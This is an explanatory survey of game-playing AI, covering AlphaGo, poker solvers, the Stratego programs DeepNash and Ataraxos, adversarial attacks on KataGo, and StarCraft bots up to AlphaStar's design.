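The policy network learned to predict the moves of strong players from about 30 million positions. It picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier systems. The developers then improved a copy by self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the original.

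The value network estimated which side would win. When the developers trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same winner. They therefore generated 30 million self-play games and used only one position from each.

During play, the policy network guided a tree search much like the one AlphaZero later used in chess. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. If the network gave +0.2 and the playout ended in a loss (−1), the score was −0.4. The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger copy trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of moves.

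In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five official games against the European champion, Fan Hui, but lost two of five unofficial games played at a faster pace. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the most successful Go players in history, in Seoul without a handicap. Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth, as he recalled in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. AlphaGo won the fifth.

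In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which its policy network estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the search had found that the move was good. In the fourth game, Lee played an unlikely move, move 78. One move later, the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo had misjudged the position and had not searched the right line deeply enough to correct the error.

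A player facing an equally strong opponent has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, so the 4–1 result showed little more than that AlphaGo had reached champion level. Stronger evidence came around New Year 2017, when an improved version won 60 online games against leading professionals without a loss, although at a fast pace that favours computers. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in slow games.

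### Why a poker player has to bluff at random

Both Go players can see the whole board, but a poker player can't see the opponent's cards. This changes what good play is, as a very small game can show.

Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Anna draws either an ace or a queen, with equal probability, and does not show it. Ben holds a king, which both players know. Anna can have both cards turned up immediately, with the higher card winning the pot, or she can bet another chip first. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose the pot, or call by adding a chip. Anna should always bet with an ace. A bet with a queen is a bluff, which wins only if Ben folds.

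The table gives Anna's average gain per hand in chips.

| | Ben always folds to a bet | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Anna never bluffs | 0 | +½ |
| Anna always bluffs | +1 | 0 |

If Anna follows either rule, Ben can respond so that she gains nothing. If she instead bluffs with one queen in three, chosen at random, she gains ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓ when Ben always folds and ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ when he always calls. She therefore earns a third of a chip per hand whatever he does, even if he knows her strategy. Ben can hold her to that amount by calling two bets in three.

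A strategy like this, which chooses among moves with fixed probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. The two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays both roles equally often can't lose on average.

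Ordinary look-ahead cannot find such a strategy. After Anna bets, the value of Ben's position depends on how often she would have bet with a queen, and the game tree below that position does not contain this information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the basic difference from chess and Go. In games with hidden cards or pieces, the value of a decision depends on how the players would have acted with different ones, as well as on what they do next.

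### Minimising regret

Poker programs find good mixed strategies by playing against themselves and tracking regret. The regret for an option is the total amount by which a player would have done better by always choosing it. In each round, the player chooses among the options with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

Suppose Anna and Ben both start by choosing at random with equal probability. Always bluffing would earn Anna ½ on average and never bluffing would earn her ¼, while her mixture earns ⅜. Her regret is therefore +⅛ for bluffing and −⅛ for not bluffing, so in the second round she always bluffs. The same calculation makes Ben always call. Anna now earns 0, but would have earned ½ by not bluffing, so her regret for not bluffing rises from −⅛ to +⅜. Her regret for bluffing stays at +⅛, so she bluffs a quarter of the time in the third round. The two strategies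 keep swinging, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium, in which Anna bluffs a third of the time and Ben calls two thirds of the time.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, introduced in 2007, extends this to games with many decisions. The program keeps separate regrets for every situation a player can distinguish, such as a particular hand after a particular series of bets. It weights each regret by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices were to lead there. In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues at the University of Alberta applied a faster version to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their strategy is so close to perfect that a person could play against it for a lifetime without being able to show statistically that it is imperfect.

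### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far larger. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Libratus for the two-player version and described it in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

Before the match, Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes. Later in each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, using the opponent's actual bets. This strategy kept the opponent from gaining by steering play into that situation. Overnight, it worked out responses to bet sizes that its opponents had often used but the simplified game left out.

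In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists over 20 days. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open the betting. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used the same deals for two of the professionals, giving one the cards that Libratus held against the other.

The large sample was necessary. A standard deviation of about 15 big blinds per hand roughly fits the significance that Brown and Sandholm reported. If that figure is right, the average over 1,000 hands has a standard error of 0.47 big blinds, more than three times Libratus's lead, while over 120,000 hands the standard error is only 0.043. Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, lost by about 0.09 big blinds per hand over 80,000 hands in 2015, which on the same assumption was only 1.7 standard errors from a tie.

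Pluribus, the program from *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), played six-player poker. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose, because the other players' choices can combine to hurt one player even if none of them intends it. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its results.

Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, and looked ahead during play. A search that assumed players would follow one fixed strategy after the point where it stopped could choose moves that were easy to exploit. Pluribus therefore let each player choose among four strategies from that point on: the basic strategy and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often.

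Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13, and won 0.048 big blinds per hand with a standard error of 0.025. The researchers had used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from this result, without which 10,000 hands would have been far too few. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.097. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 0.032 big blinds per hand with a standard error of 0.015. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that Pluribus beat strong professionals on average. They are weaker evidence that it would have been the favourite against every one of them, and much weaker evidence than Libratus provided.

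### Stratego and the hidden army

Poker programs could reason about every hand an opponent might hold because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. When a piece moves onto an opposing piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag, and may have to hide the identity of an important piece for hundreds of moves.

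DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego entirely by self-play. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning* (2022). Simple self-play tends to swing between extremes, as Anna's bluffing did, and averaging thousands of successive neural networks is hard. During training, DeepNash was therefore penalized for departing from a reference strategy, which damped the swings. Once play had settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference, and the process repeated.

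DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this ranked it third among the site's players, and it also won nearly every game against existing Stratego programs. DeepNash played close to champion level but still ranked behind the best human players.

Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, overtook them at a small fraction of the cost. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learn from the same self-play games. Training starts with large changes to the strategy and a strong pull towards random play, and reduces both over time. When the pull weakened too soon, the program improved quickly at first but lost variety in its play and often became easy to exploit.

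Ataraxos also searches during a game, which DeepNash hardly did. The search requires likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, which another network, the belief network, supplies. The researchers trained this network on games the finished program had played against itself. In each position, it received only what one player could see and learned to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces.

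The network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account. Suppose two pieces remain hidden, one the Flag and the other a Bomb, and the left one has a 70% chance of being the Flag. Separate guesses would produce two Flags 21% of the time and two Bombs another 21%, both of which are impossible. If the network first guesses that the left piece is the Flag, it can then identify the right one as the Bomb. During training, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network to help it handle human opponents, who play very differently from Ataraxos.

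Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws a collection of possible boards from the belief network.
2. It tries each candidate move on these boards and plays on for up to 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the positions that result.
4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, by a limited amount, and then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

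The match version used 1,000 of these playouts and took about 1.26 seconds per move. The last step matters because always playing the move with the highest estimate would make the program predictable.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | about 5 billion | 163 million |
| Relative cost of training | about 500 | 1 |
| Search during play | essentially none | 1,000 playouts |
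| Main human test | 50 ranked games on Gravon | 20 games against Pim Niemeijer |
| Score | 84% | 85%, counting draws as half |

The scores are nearly the same, but the programs faced different opponents. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He lost to Ataraxos by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. If the players were equally strong and the games independent, the program would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach, but this should have helped him. He had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned a bonus for every win or draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all 20 games.

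The match took place in 2025, but MIT did not announce the result until September 2026, in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees. A version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Ataraxos is very probably superhuman by the standard of a long, fair match. Its 163 million training games show that mastering a game with this much hidden information no longer requires an industrial budget, if researchers can simulate the game quickly.

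### How weak strategies beat a strong Go program

Niemeijer looked for weaknesses for three weeks and found few. Researchers had much more success in Go, where they trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. KataGo is a free program that David Wu developed from AlphaZero's methods, and professionals use it to study the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an attacking program only to beat it. The attacker's search used a copy of KataGo to work out the replies KataGo would make, instead of assuming the best ones. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

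The attacker usually let KataGo surround some of its stones and then surrounded the resulting ring from outside. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a huge group. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beat nearly all people. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put players in a single order.

People could also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. Taken literally, the definition of superhuman would exclude that program, because Pelrine would have been the favourite in a long match. A computer had found the weakness for him, and the program could not learn from its losses. These conditions might seem unfair to the program, but human champions also face opponents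 who prepare with computers, and most programs in use do not learn between games. KataGo was far stronger than any person at ordinary Go but unreliable against someone who knew where it failed, and ratings from ordinary games do not measure that reliability.

Repairing the weakness proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had added positions with the dangerous rings to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most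 of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. Go is a favourable case for a defence, since the rules are fixed and the program can generate as many practice games as it needs. More self-play therefore cannot be assumed to remove such flaws.

### A professional's series win in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game series in Seoul, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The headline of PC Gamer's September article, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omitted the handicap.

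The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game on July 17, won the second by 4.5 points on July 19, and won the third by 11.5 on July 21.

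Two stones are roughly equal to one extra move at the start, as Lantz wrote in *go lives*. Lantz called this only a slight advantage, but an early move in Go is worth a great deal, and 羊城晚报 valued the handicap at about 17 points. According to 观察者网, Shin began the last game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. If that had been his real chance in every game, the probability of his losing at least one of the three would have been only 3%. But the estimate applies to play between equals, and KataGo was stronger than Shin.

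Shin won without using the ring trick. After losing the first game in heavy fighting, he avoided complications and protected his lead. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Few people had expected him to win the series, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap.

Shin said that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Efimenko (2026), in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, gives the same reason for the handicap. Live in the Future also estimated the remaining gap by subtracting Shin's winning margins from the value of the handicap, which gives about 13.5 points for the second game and 7 for the third. These estimates are not reliable, because a player who is safely ahead often gives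 up points to avoid risk. The three games show at most that two stones and a large time advantage made the contest roughly even.

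## Why StarCraft was harder, and how programs fared before 2019

StarCraft players, like Stratego players, face a hidden army. But a Stratego program moves one piece at a time and can take a second over each move, while a StarCraft player may have 200 units to command, and the game continues while the player thinks. Professionals won every publicised match against a program until December 2018.

### The first minutes of a match

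In the original StarCraft, each player begins with a main building, four workers and 50 minerals, just enough to train a fifth worker. A worker brings back 8 minerals per trip, so the new one recovers its cost after seven trips and keeps mining for the rest of the game. Players therefore train workers almost continuously. They spend the remaining minerals on buildings that produce soldiers or unlock stronger units, many of which also cost gas, the game's second resource.

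Players call the planned order of these first purchases a build order. It resembles a chess opening, except that neither player can see the other's. A "fog of war" hides everything outside the sight of a player's own units, so each player usually sends a worker across the map to find the enemy base and see what is being built there. The opponent tries to kill this scout or chase it away.

Suppose the scout finds a spawning pool much earlier than usual. The Zerg race needs this building to produce zerglings, which are small, fast fighters, so the opponent is preparing a rush. The pool costs 200 minerals and uses up a worker worth 50, and the first six zerglings cost another 150, so the attack costs as much as eight workers. If the zerglings arrive before the defender has any soldiers, they can kill the workers and end the game within minutes. If the defender saw the pool in time and has soldiers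 ready, the attack fails and leaves the attacker with the weaker economy. In *StarCraft bots*, Jay treats this as the basic choice in all StarCraft strategy, where spending more on the economy, technology or the army leaves less for the other two.

If no early attack comes, both players usually expand by building a second base next to fresh minerals. This is another gamble, because the new base costs many minerals and takes time to earn them back. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings or when the opponent surrenders. Games last about ten minutes on average (Kim, Kim and colleagues, *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, 2018), but some continue for more than an hour.

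Players choose among three races with different units and buildings. The Terrans are versatile, the Protoss have strong but expensive units, and the Zerg produce cheap, weak units in large numbers. The races are well balanced, but each needs its own build orders, and a plan that works against one may fail against another.

Players divide the skills of the game into macro and micro. Macro is managing the economy, which means training workers, expanding on time and keeping every production building busy. Micro is controlling individual units, especially in battle. For example, a unit with a long-range weapon can shoot at a slower enemy, step back while the weapon reloads, and shoot again. People have to divide their attention between the two, while a program can do both at once.

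Good play also depends on how a battle fits into the rest of the game. Jay describes a 2015 game between two former professionals, in which the Zerg player Zero slipped past the main army of the Terran player Mind and attacked Mind's base. Zero's units did as much damage as they could before they died. Taken alone, the attack was a suicide mission, but it kept Mind busy while Zero built a new base in a far corner. The extra income soon gave Zero an overwhelming army.

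### What makes the game hard for a program

The original game updates 24 times a second, and both players can give orders at every update. A 25-minute game has 36,000 updates, while a typical game of chess has about 80 plies. The game is also slow to simulate. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) reported in their paper *StarCraft II* that a single processor thread could run the sequel at 200 to 700 updates per second on full-size maps, while a real game runs at 22.4. Between one update of a real game and the next, a program could simulate 9 to 31 updates, or about 0.4 to 1.4 seconds of one possible future. More threads would let it simulate more futures, but not look further ahead.

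Because parts of the map are hidden, a StarCraft player can't be certain even of the current state of the game. In a 2009 game that Jay recounts, the Protoss professional Horang2 hid a worker on the east side of the base of a Terran player, Light. Light checked the north side twice. Immediately after the second check, Horang2 moved the worker north and put up buildings there for a surprise attack, which won the game. He had probably learned the timing of Light's checks from earlier games. To avoid such a trap, a program has to keep track of both what it saw and what might have changed since it last looked. Poker and Stratego programs consider many possible hands or arrangements, but a StarCraft opponent keeps producing new units out of sight.

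According to Ontañón and colleagues, little research had dealt with this problem by 2013, and much of the work on strategy games assumed that the program could see everything. The computer opponents in most commercial games could see the whole map, and some sent out unnecessary scouts so that human players would not notice the cheating.

The number of units also made StarCraft harder, because each added unit multiplies the possible combinations of orders. Three units with ten options each have 1,000 combinations, and 50 such units have 10⁵⁰. A program can avoid considering all of these by controlling each unit separately, but then the units may not work together, and ten soldiers that attack one at a time are much weaker than ten that attack at once.

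Rewards in StarCraft arrive late. A ten-minute game of StarCraft II has about 13,400 updates, so a program that acts on every eighth update makes about 1,680 decisions before it learns whether it has won. Training one more worker in the first minute may matter only when the armies meet in the eighth minute. Many reinforcement-learning programs also discount later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, a win 1,680 decisions later counts for about one twenty-millionth of its full value.

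TD-Gammon could start learning from random play because even random backgammon games produce a winner. In StarCraft, random commands rarely achieve anything. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in a small exercise where the goal was to produce as many marines (the basic Terran soldiers) as possible. Random actions produced fewer than one on average, while a novice-level DeepMind game tester produced 138.

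Finally, strategies can beat each other in a circle. An early rush often beats a quick expansion, a quick expansion outgrows a cautious defence, and a cautious defence stops the rush. The top three programs in the 2011 contest for StarCraft bots formed a similar circle. Skynet won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against AIUR, and AIUR won 19 of 30 against Skynet. The last result is less certain, since AIUR would win at least 19 of 30 about 10% of the time if the two were equally strong. A change that helps a program against one opponent can therefore make it weaker against another.

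### What 10¹⁶⁸⁵ positions means

Articles about StarCraft often illustrate its difficulty with the number of possible positions. Ontañón and colleagues estimated this number at 10¹⁶⁸⁵, or about 16,384⁴⁰⁰, because each of 400 units can be on any of 16,384 squares.

This number depends heavily on how one counts. The estimate counts two positions separately even if they differ only in that two identical marines have swapped places. If all 400 units were interchangeable, dividing by the number of ways to order them would leave about 10⁸¹⁷. But the estimate uses the large squares on which the game places buildings. Units move on a grid with 16 times as many squares, and on that grid the original method gives about 10²¹⁶⁷.

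Estimates of the number of available actions differ even more. A unit typically has 20 to 30 actions, but the range of 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ is based on only ten per unit because units are often busy. With 25 per unit, the upper figure would be about 10²⁸⁰. For StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues gave about 10⁸ for one interface in 2017 and 10²⁶ for another in 2019.

Much of the 10⁸ can come from a single command, which selects units by drawing a rectangle around them. On a screen of 84 by 84 points, there are 84⁴ ways to choose two corners. The player can either replace the current selection or add to it, which doubles the total to about 100 million. Most of these choices are practically the same, since moving a corner by one point usually selects the same units.

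Moving one worker a single square in StarCraft rarely matters, whereas moving one chess pawn a single square can decide the game. StarCraft's large number of positions is therefore not a serious problem if a program can group similar ones together. Uriarte and Ontañón tried several such simplifications for game-tree search in StarCraft, and each gave a different branching factor. The difficulty was finding one that made the game small enough to search but kept the details that decide games. The number of positions also failed to predict the order in which programs mastered other games. Stratego has far fewer positions than Go, but programs took years longer to master it.

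### From Buro's call to annual contests

In 2003 Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, called on AI researchers to take up real-time strategy games. Buro and Furtak made the case at greater length in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research* and gave three reasons why computer opponents were still poor by human standards. The games had many objects, hidden information and fast action; game companies reserved only about 15% of a computer's processing time and memory for AI; and researchers had no contests like those that had driven progress in chess.

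One of Buro and Furtak's examples came from Warcraft II, an earlier Blizzard game. Strips of trees separated both players' starting areas from a gold mine in the centre of the map. Human players soon saw that they should cut through the trees at once and claim the mine. The computer player began cutting only after its own gold had run out, and lost. Buro and Furtak still thought there was a good chance of building a strong system "within a couple of years".

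Commercial games had no official way to connect an outside program, so Buro's group wrote a free game engine called ORTS. ORTS contests ran from 2006 to 2009, with separate categories for tasks such as gathering resources and small battles. In 2009 enthusiasts released BWAPI, an unofficial programming interface for StarCraft with its expansion, Brood War. Buro and Churchill (2012) explained in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* that researchers quickly switched to BWAPI, partly because it let them test programs against strong human players.

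The first large contest took place in 2010 at AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in digital entertainment. Overmind, a Zerg bot from the University of California, Berkeley, won. It relied on mutalisks, fast flying units that can shoot while moving. Each mutalisk steered as if targets attracted it and threats pushed it away. This technique suits a program because it requires constant small corrections to many units.

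Overmind's developers later realised that an early rush could easily beat this strategy. They entered a different bot in 2011 and finished seventh. Skynet, a Protoss bot, won that year and the next. From 2011 the organisers required entrants to publish their code, so newcomers could start from an existing bot. Other contests began around the same time, and a website ran games between bots continuously. In late 2012 a newcomer called KillerBot topped the website's rankings for more than a month with a fixed strategy that no other bot could counter. Ximp, another newcomer with a different fixed strategy, then overtook it.

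### How a typical bot worked

A typical bot consisted of separate modules, most of them hand-written rules. In UAlbertaBot, from the University of Alberta, one module chose the overall strategy, and others managed workers, production, building placement, scouting and combat. The combat module divided the army into squads, and lower-level modules controlled the units in each squad. This arrangement made a huge problem manageable, but the modules could conflict. During an attack, for instance, the same workers could be needed both to keep mining and to fight.

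Developers resolved such conflicts in different ways. In BroodwarBotQ, modules bid for units according to how useful the units would be and how important the task was. BTHAI gave resources to whichever module requested them first. AIUR used a module to allocate all its resources, and picked one of several "moods", such as rush or defence, at random before each game.

Some modules used search. UAlbertaBot's production module took a list of units and buildings and searched for the fastest way to produce them. Its plans did not account for enemy interference, so it made a new one if the enemy interfered. The bot also ran simplified simulations of a coming battle to decide whether to attack or retreat. In 2012 researchers adapted alpha-beta search to fights with up to eight units on each side. Look-ahead therefore worked in StarCraft for small tasks with a clear goal, but these modules could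 not determine what a bot should build or why a particular battle was worth fighting.

Learning mostly helped bots choose among strategies that people had written. From 2012 bots in the AIIDE contest could save the results of their games, and the top four all used them to choose strategies. UAlbertaBot applied a rule called UCB, which in its standard form picks the strategy with the highest

w/n + √(2 ln N / n),

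where n is the number of games in which the bot has used the strategy against this opponent, w is the number of those it won, and N is the total number of games against the opponent. The second term favours strategies that the bot has rarely tried.

Suppose a rush has won 6 of 10 games against an opponent, and a slower plan has won 2 of 4. The rush scores 0.60 + 0.73 = 1.33 and the slower plan 0.50 + 1.15 = 1.65, so the bot tries the slower plan again. If the slower plan loses the next two games, its score falls to 1.29 while the rush's rises to 1.34, and the bot goes back to rushing. The method needs several games to react, and it can only choose strategies already on its list. Tscmoo, which won the AIIDE contest in 2015, learned in a similar way from a large collection of hand-written strategies.

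### People against the bots

Contest organisers regularly matched the best bots against strong human players.

| Year | Human player | Opponent | Games won by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Oriol Vinyals | Skynet | 2 of 2 |
| 2012 | Bakuryu | Skynet | 2 of 2 |
| 2015 | Djem5 | the top three AIIDE bots | 7 of 7 |
| 2017 | Song Byung-gu | MJ Bot, ZZZKBot, Tscmoo and CherryPi | 4 of 4 |

The people won all 15 games. Bots with a 20% chance of winning each game would have lost all 15 only about 4% of the time. The players and bots varied too much for a precise estimate, but the result fits the rankings on the online ladder iCCup. In 2013 Ontañón and colleagues placed the best bots there at D to D+, average amateurs at C+ to B and professionals at A− to A+.

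Vinyals, later the lead author on the AlphaStar paper, had competed at the World Cyber Games in 2001 but was out of practice. Skynet's opening rush nearly won the first game, but the bot then sent its soldiers in one at a time, which gave Vinyals time to recover. In the second game, tanks destroyed Skynet's units, which were shooting at harmless medics instead.

Bakuryu, one of the best players outside South Korea, exploited Skynet's rules more directly. A few of Bakuryu's zerglings ran around inside the bot's base, and Skynet's soldiers and half of its workers chased them in vain. Meanwhile, Bakuryu built up an economy and then a flying army. A human player in Skynet's position would have noticed that the zerglings were only there to gain time. Weaker players could also learn to exploit bots. Jay wrote that bots could beat an average player once, but that the player had usually found a way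 to win by the next game.

In October 2017 Song, a former world champion, beat four bots at Sejong University in Seoul. *AI still has long way to go* (Lee, 2017) reported that the university's own MJ Bot lasted about ten minutes and the other three, including Facebook's CherryPi, less than six each. MJ Bot had already lost most of its practice games against 20 people. Its lead developer, Kim Kyung-joong, said that it followed scripts and could not make decisions during a game. Song was impressed by how well MJ Bot had prepared for his attacks, but found that all four bots played in a stereotyped way. He predicted that people might start losing to bots within three or four years if companies such as Google and Facebook invested more, and this happened 14 months later, although in StarCraft II.

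These matches involved only a few strong players. Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of players by having 45 people play 270 games against 18 of the best bots from the 2011 to 2015 contests. The people won 237 games. Novices lost 25 of their 90 games, intermediate players lost 7 of 90, and experts lost 1 of 90. Most of the experts were strong amateurs, so the bots were further behind professionals than they were behind the experts in this test.

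The researchers also ran 9,450 games among 15 of the bots. On average, bots won 74% of their games against bots from earlier years and 25% against bots from later years, so they were clearly getting better at beating each other. But the human players' ratings of the bots' play had almost no correlation with these results (0.05) and did not rise over the years. About 15 of the humans' 33 losses came against the six bots from 2015. Those bots won about 17% of their games against people and the older ones 10%, a slight hint of progress that chance could easily explain.

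The players complained most about poor decision-making in combat. Many bots scouted the enemy's army but went on producing the units they had already planned. They also fought on unfavourable ground and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. Unit control received the highest average score, at only 3 out of 5, even though the bots usually issued over ten times as many commands per minute as people.

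### The 2017 learning environment for StarCraft II

Hardly anyone had tried to learn the whole game by reinforcement learning before August 2017, when DeepMind and Blizzard released tools for doing this in StarCraft II. BWAPI had given bots an exact list of the visible units and let them command each one directly, but the new environment offered an interface similar to a human player's. A program saw a simplified picture of one part of the map and a small overview of the rest, and had about 300 types of command, such as selecting the units in a rectangle or sending them to a point. In the experiments it acted on every eighth update, or about 180 times per minute, which is typical of an intermediate player.

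Vinyals and colleagues then tested three kinds of neural network with a standard learning method. After a series of decisions, the method changes the weights in proportion to

(G − v) × ∇ log π(a),

where G is the reward that followed, v is the reward the network had predicted, and π(a) is the probability it had given to the action it took. If the result is better than predicted, the action becomes more likely, and if it is worse, less likely. This explains why constant defeat teaches so little. A program that always loses soon learns to predict a loss, so G and v are both −1, the difference is zero, and no action looks better than any other.

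The researchers trained each network with 100 different settings, and each run lasted the equivalent of nearly seven years of continuous play. In the full game, the networks faced the easiest of StarCraft II's ten levels of built-in computer opponent. None learned to win a single game. The most successful one avoided many defeats by lifting its Terran buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, until the game ended in a tie after 30 minutes.

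The researchers also tried rewarding the networks with the game's own running score, which rises as a player collects resources. This gave much more frequent feedback, but most networks then left their first workers mining and built nothing. Anything that interrupted the mining lowered the score in the short run, and the networks never learned to build more workers, which would have raised it later.

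They did better on seven small exercises, five of which appear in the table. The third column shows the best average score among the three networks.

| Exercise | Random actions | Best network | DeepMind game tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a marked spot | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect minerals lying on the map | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Defeat a group of enemy roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
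| Collect minerals and gas with workers | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The networks matched or beat the novice at moving and at one kind of fighting, tasks where the reward comes soon after the action. They were worst at building marines, which requires training workers, then building supply depots, then building barracks. This exercise was also the closest to the full game, even though it allowed only the few commands the task needed.

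These were baselines for basic methods that learned from scratch, and Vinyals and colleagues expected recordings of human games to help. Programs improved quickly against the built-in opponents. *TStarBots* (2018) described two programs, one using reinforcement learning and one using hand-written rules, that beat all ten levels, including three that cheat with extra resources or a view of the whole map. But both programs played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map, and beating the built-in opponents was a low standard because they follow fixed rules that are easy to exploit.

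### Why a largely hand-written bot won in 2018

In the 2018 AIIDE contest for the original StarCraft, bots built on hand-written rules played against bots that used newer learning methods. SAIDA, a Terran bot from the South Korean company Samsung SDS, won 2,484 games and lost 106 in a field of 27, according to the company. A team from Facebook and a group in China, which both relied more on machine learning, finished second and third.

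MIT Technology Review reported that SAIDA's developers had written rules for responding to each strategy the opponent might use. A version that used reinforcement learning was not ready in time. People had also chosen the winning bot's strategies, but a trained model decided when to attack, and the company said it had also used 110,000 recorded professional games.

This was enough partly because most bots played a small number of fixed strategies, so a bot that scouted well and had a prepared answer to each could beat nearly all of them. People had spent twenty years working out such answers, and a programmer could code one in an afternoon, while a learning program would have had to discover it through a huge number of games. SAIDA also had a head start and an unusually large team. Samsung SDS's *SAIDA* lists eight developers, who began in January 2018 with UAlbertaBot's published code and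 restructured it completely.

Facebook's entry had a different difficulty. It used a neural network to choose among build orders, and the team could train the network only against publicly available bots, not the new ones it would meet in the contest. Afterwards, many entrants published their programs, and the team added an opening and retrained the network. *Build Order Switch Retraining Has Arrived* (Gehring, 2018) reports that the entry then won about 55–60% of its games against SAIDA. The new opening may account for some of the improvement, and SAIDA had no chance to adjust. Still, the result suggests that a lack of suitable training opponents had limited the network's performance more than any inability to learn.

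The contest's organiser, David Churchill, said the bots could beat some amateurs but were not even close to the top professionals. A few weeks later, AlphaStar won its first games against professionals in StarCraft II.

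## AlphaStar at StarCraft II

DeepMind tested two main versions of AlphaStar against people. The first won ten games against two professionals in December 2018. The second played anonymously on the game's public servers in the summer of 2019, with a restricted view of the map and tighter limits on how fast it could act. Both began by imitating people and then improved by playing against variants of themselves. A 2019 paper by Vinyals and colleagues describes the second version in detail.

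### From observations to commands

At each step, AlphaStar received a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with details such as their positions, health and current orders, so it did not have to recognise units on a screen as a person does. It also received a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares and a few totals, such as its stock of minerals. The fog of war still hid anything its own units could not see. AlphaStar also had to move a camera around the map, and for enemy units outside the camera's view the list gave their owner and position but not their type. The list also included some facts that human players have to remember or work out, such as how soon a visible enemy unit could fire again.

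A transformer processed the list of units by relating each unit to the others, and a second network processed the map. Their outputs went into a third network, whose memory carried information from one step to the next. AlphaStar needed this memory because enemy units disappeared from the list when they went out of sight.

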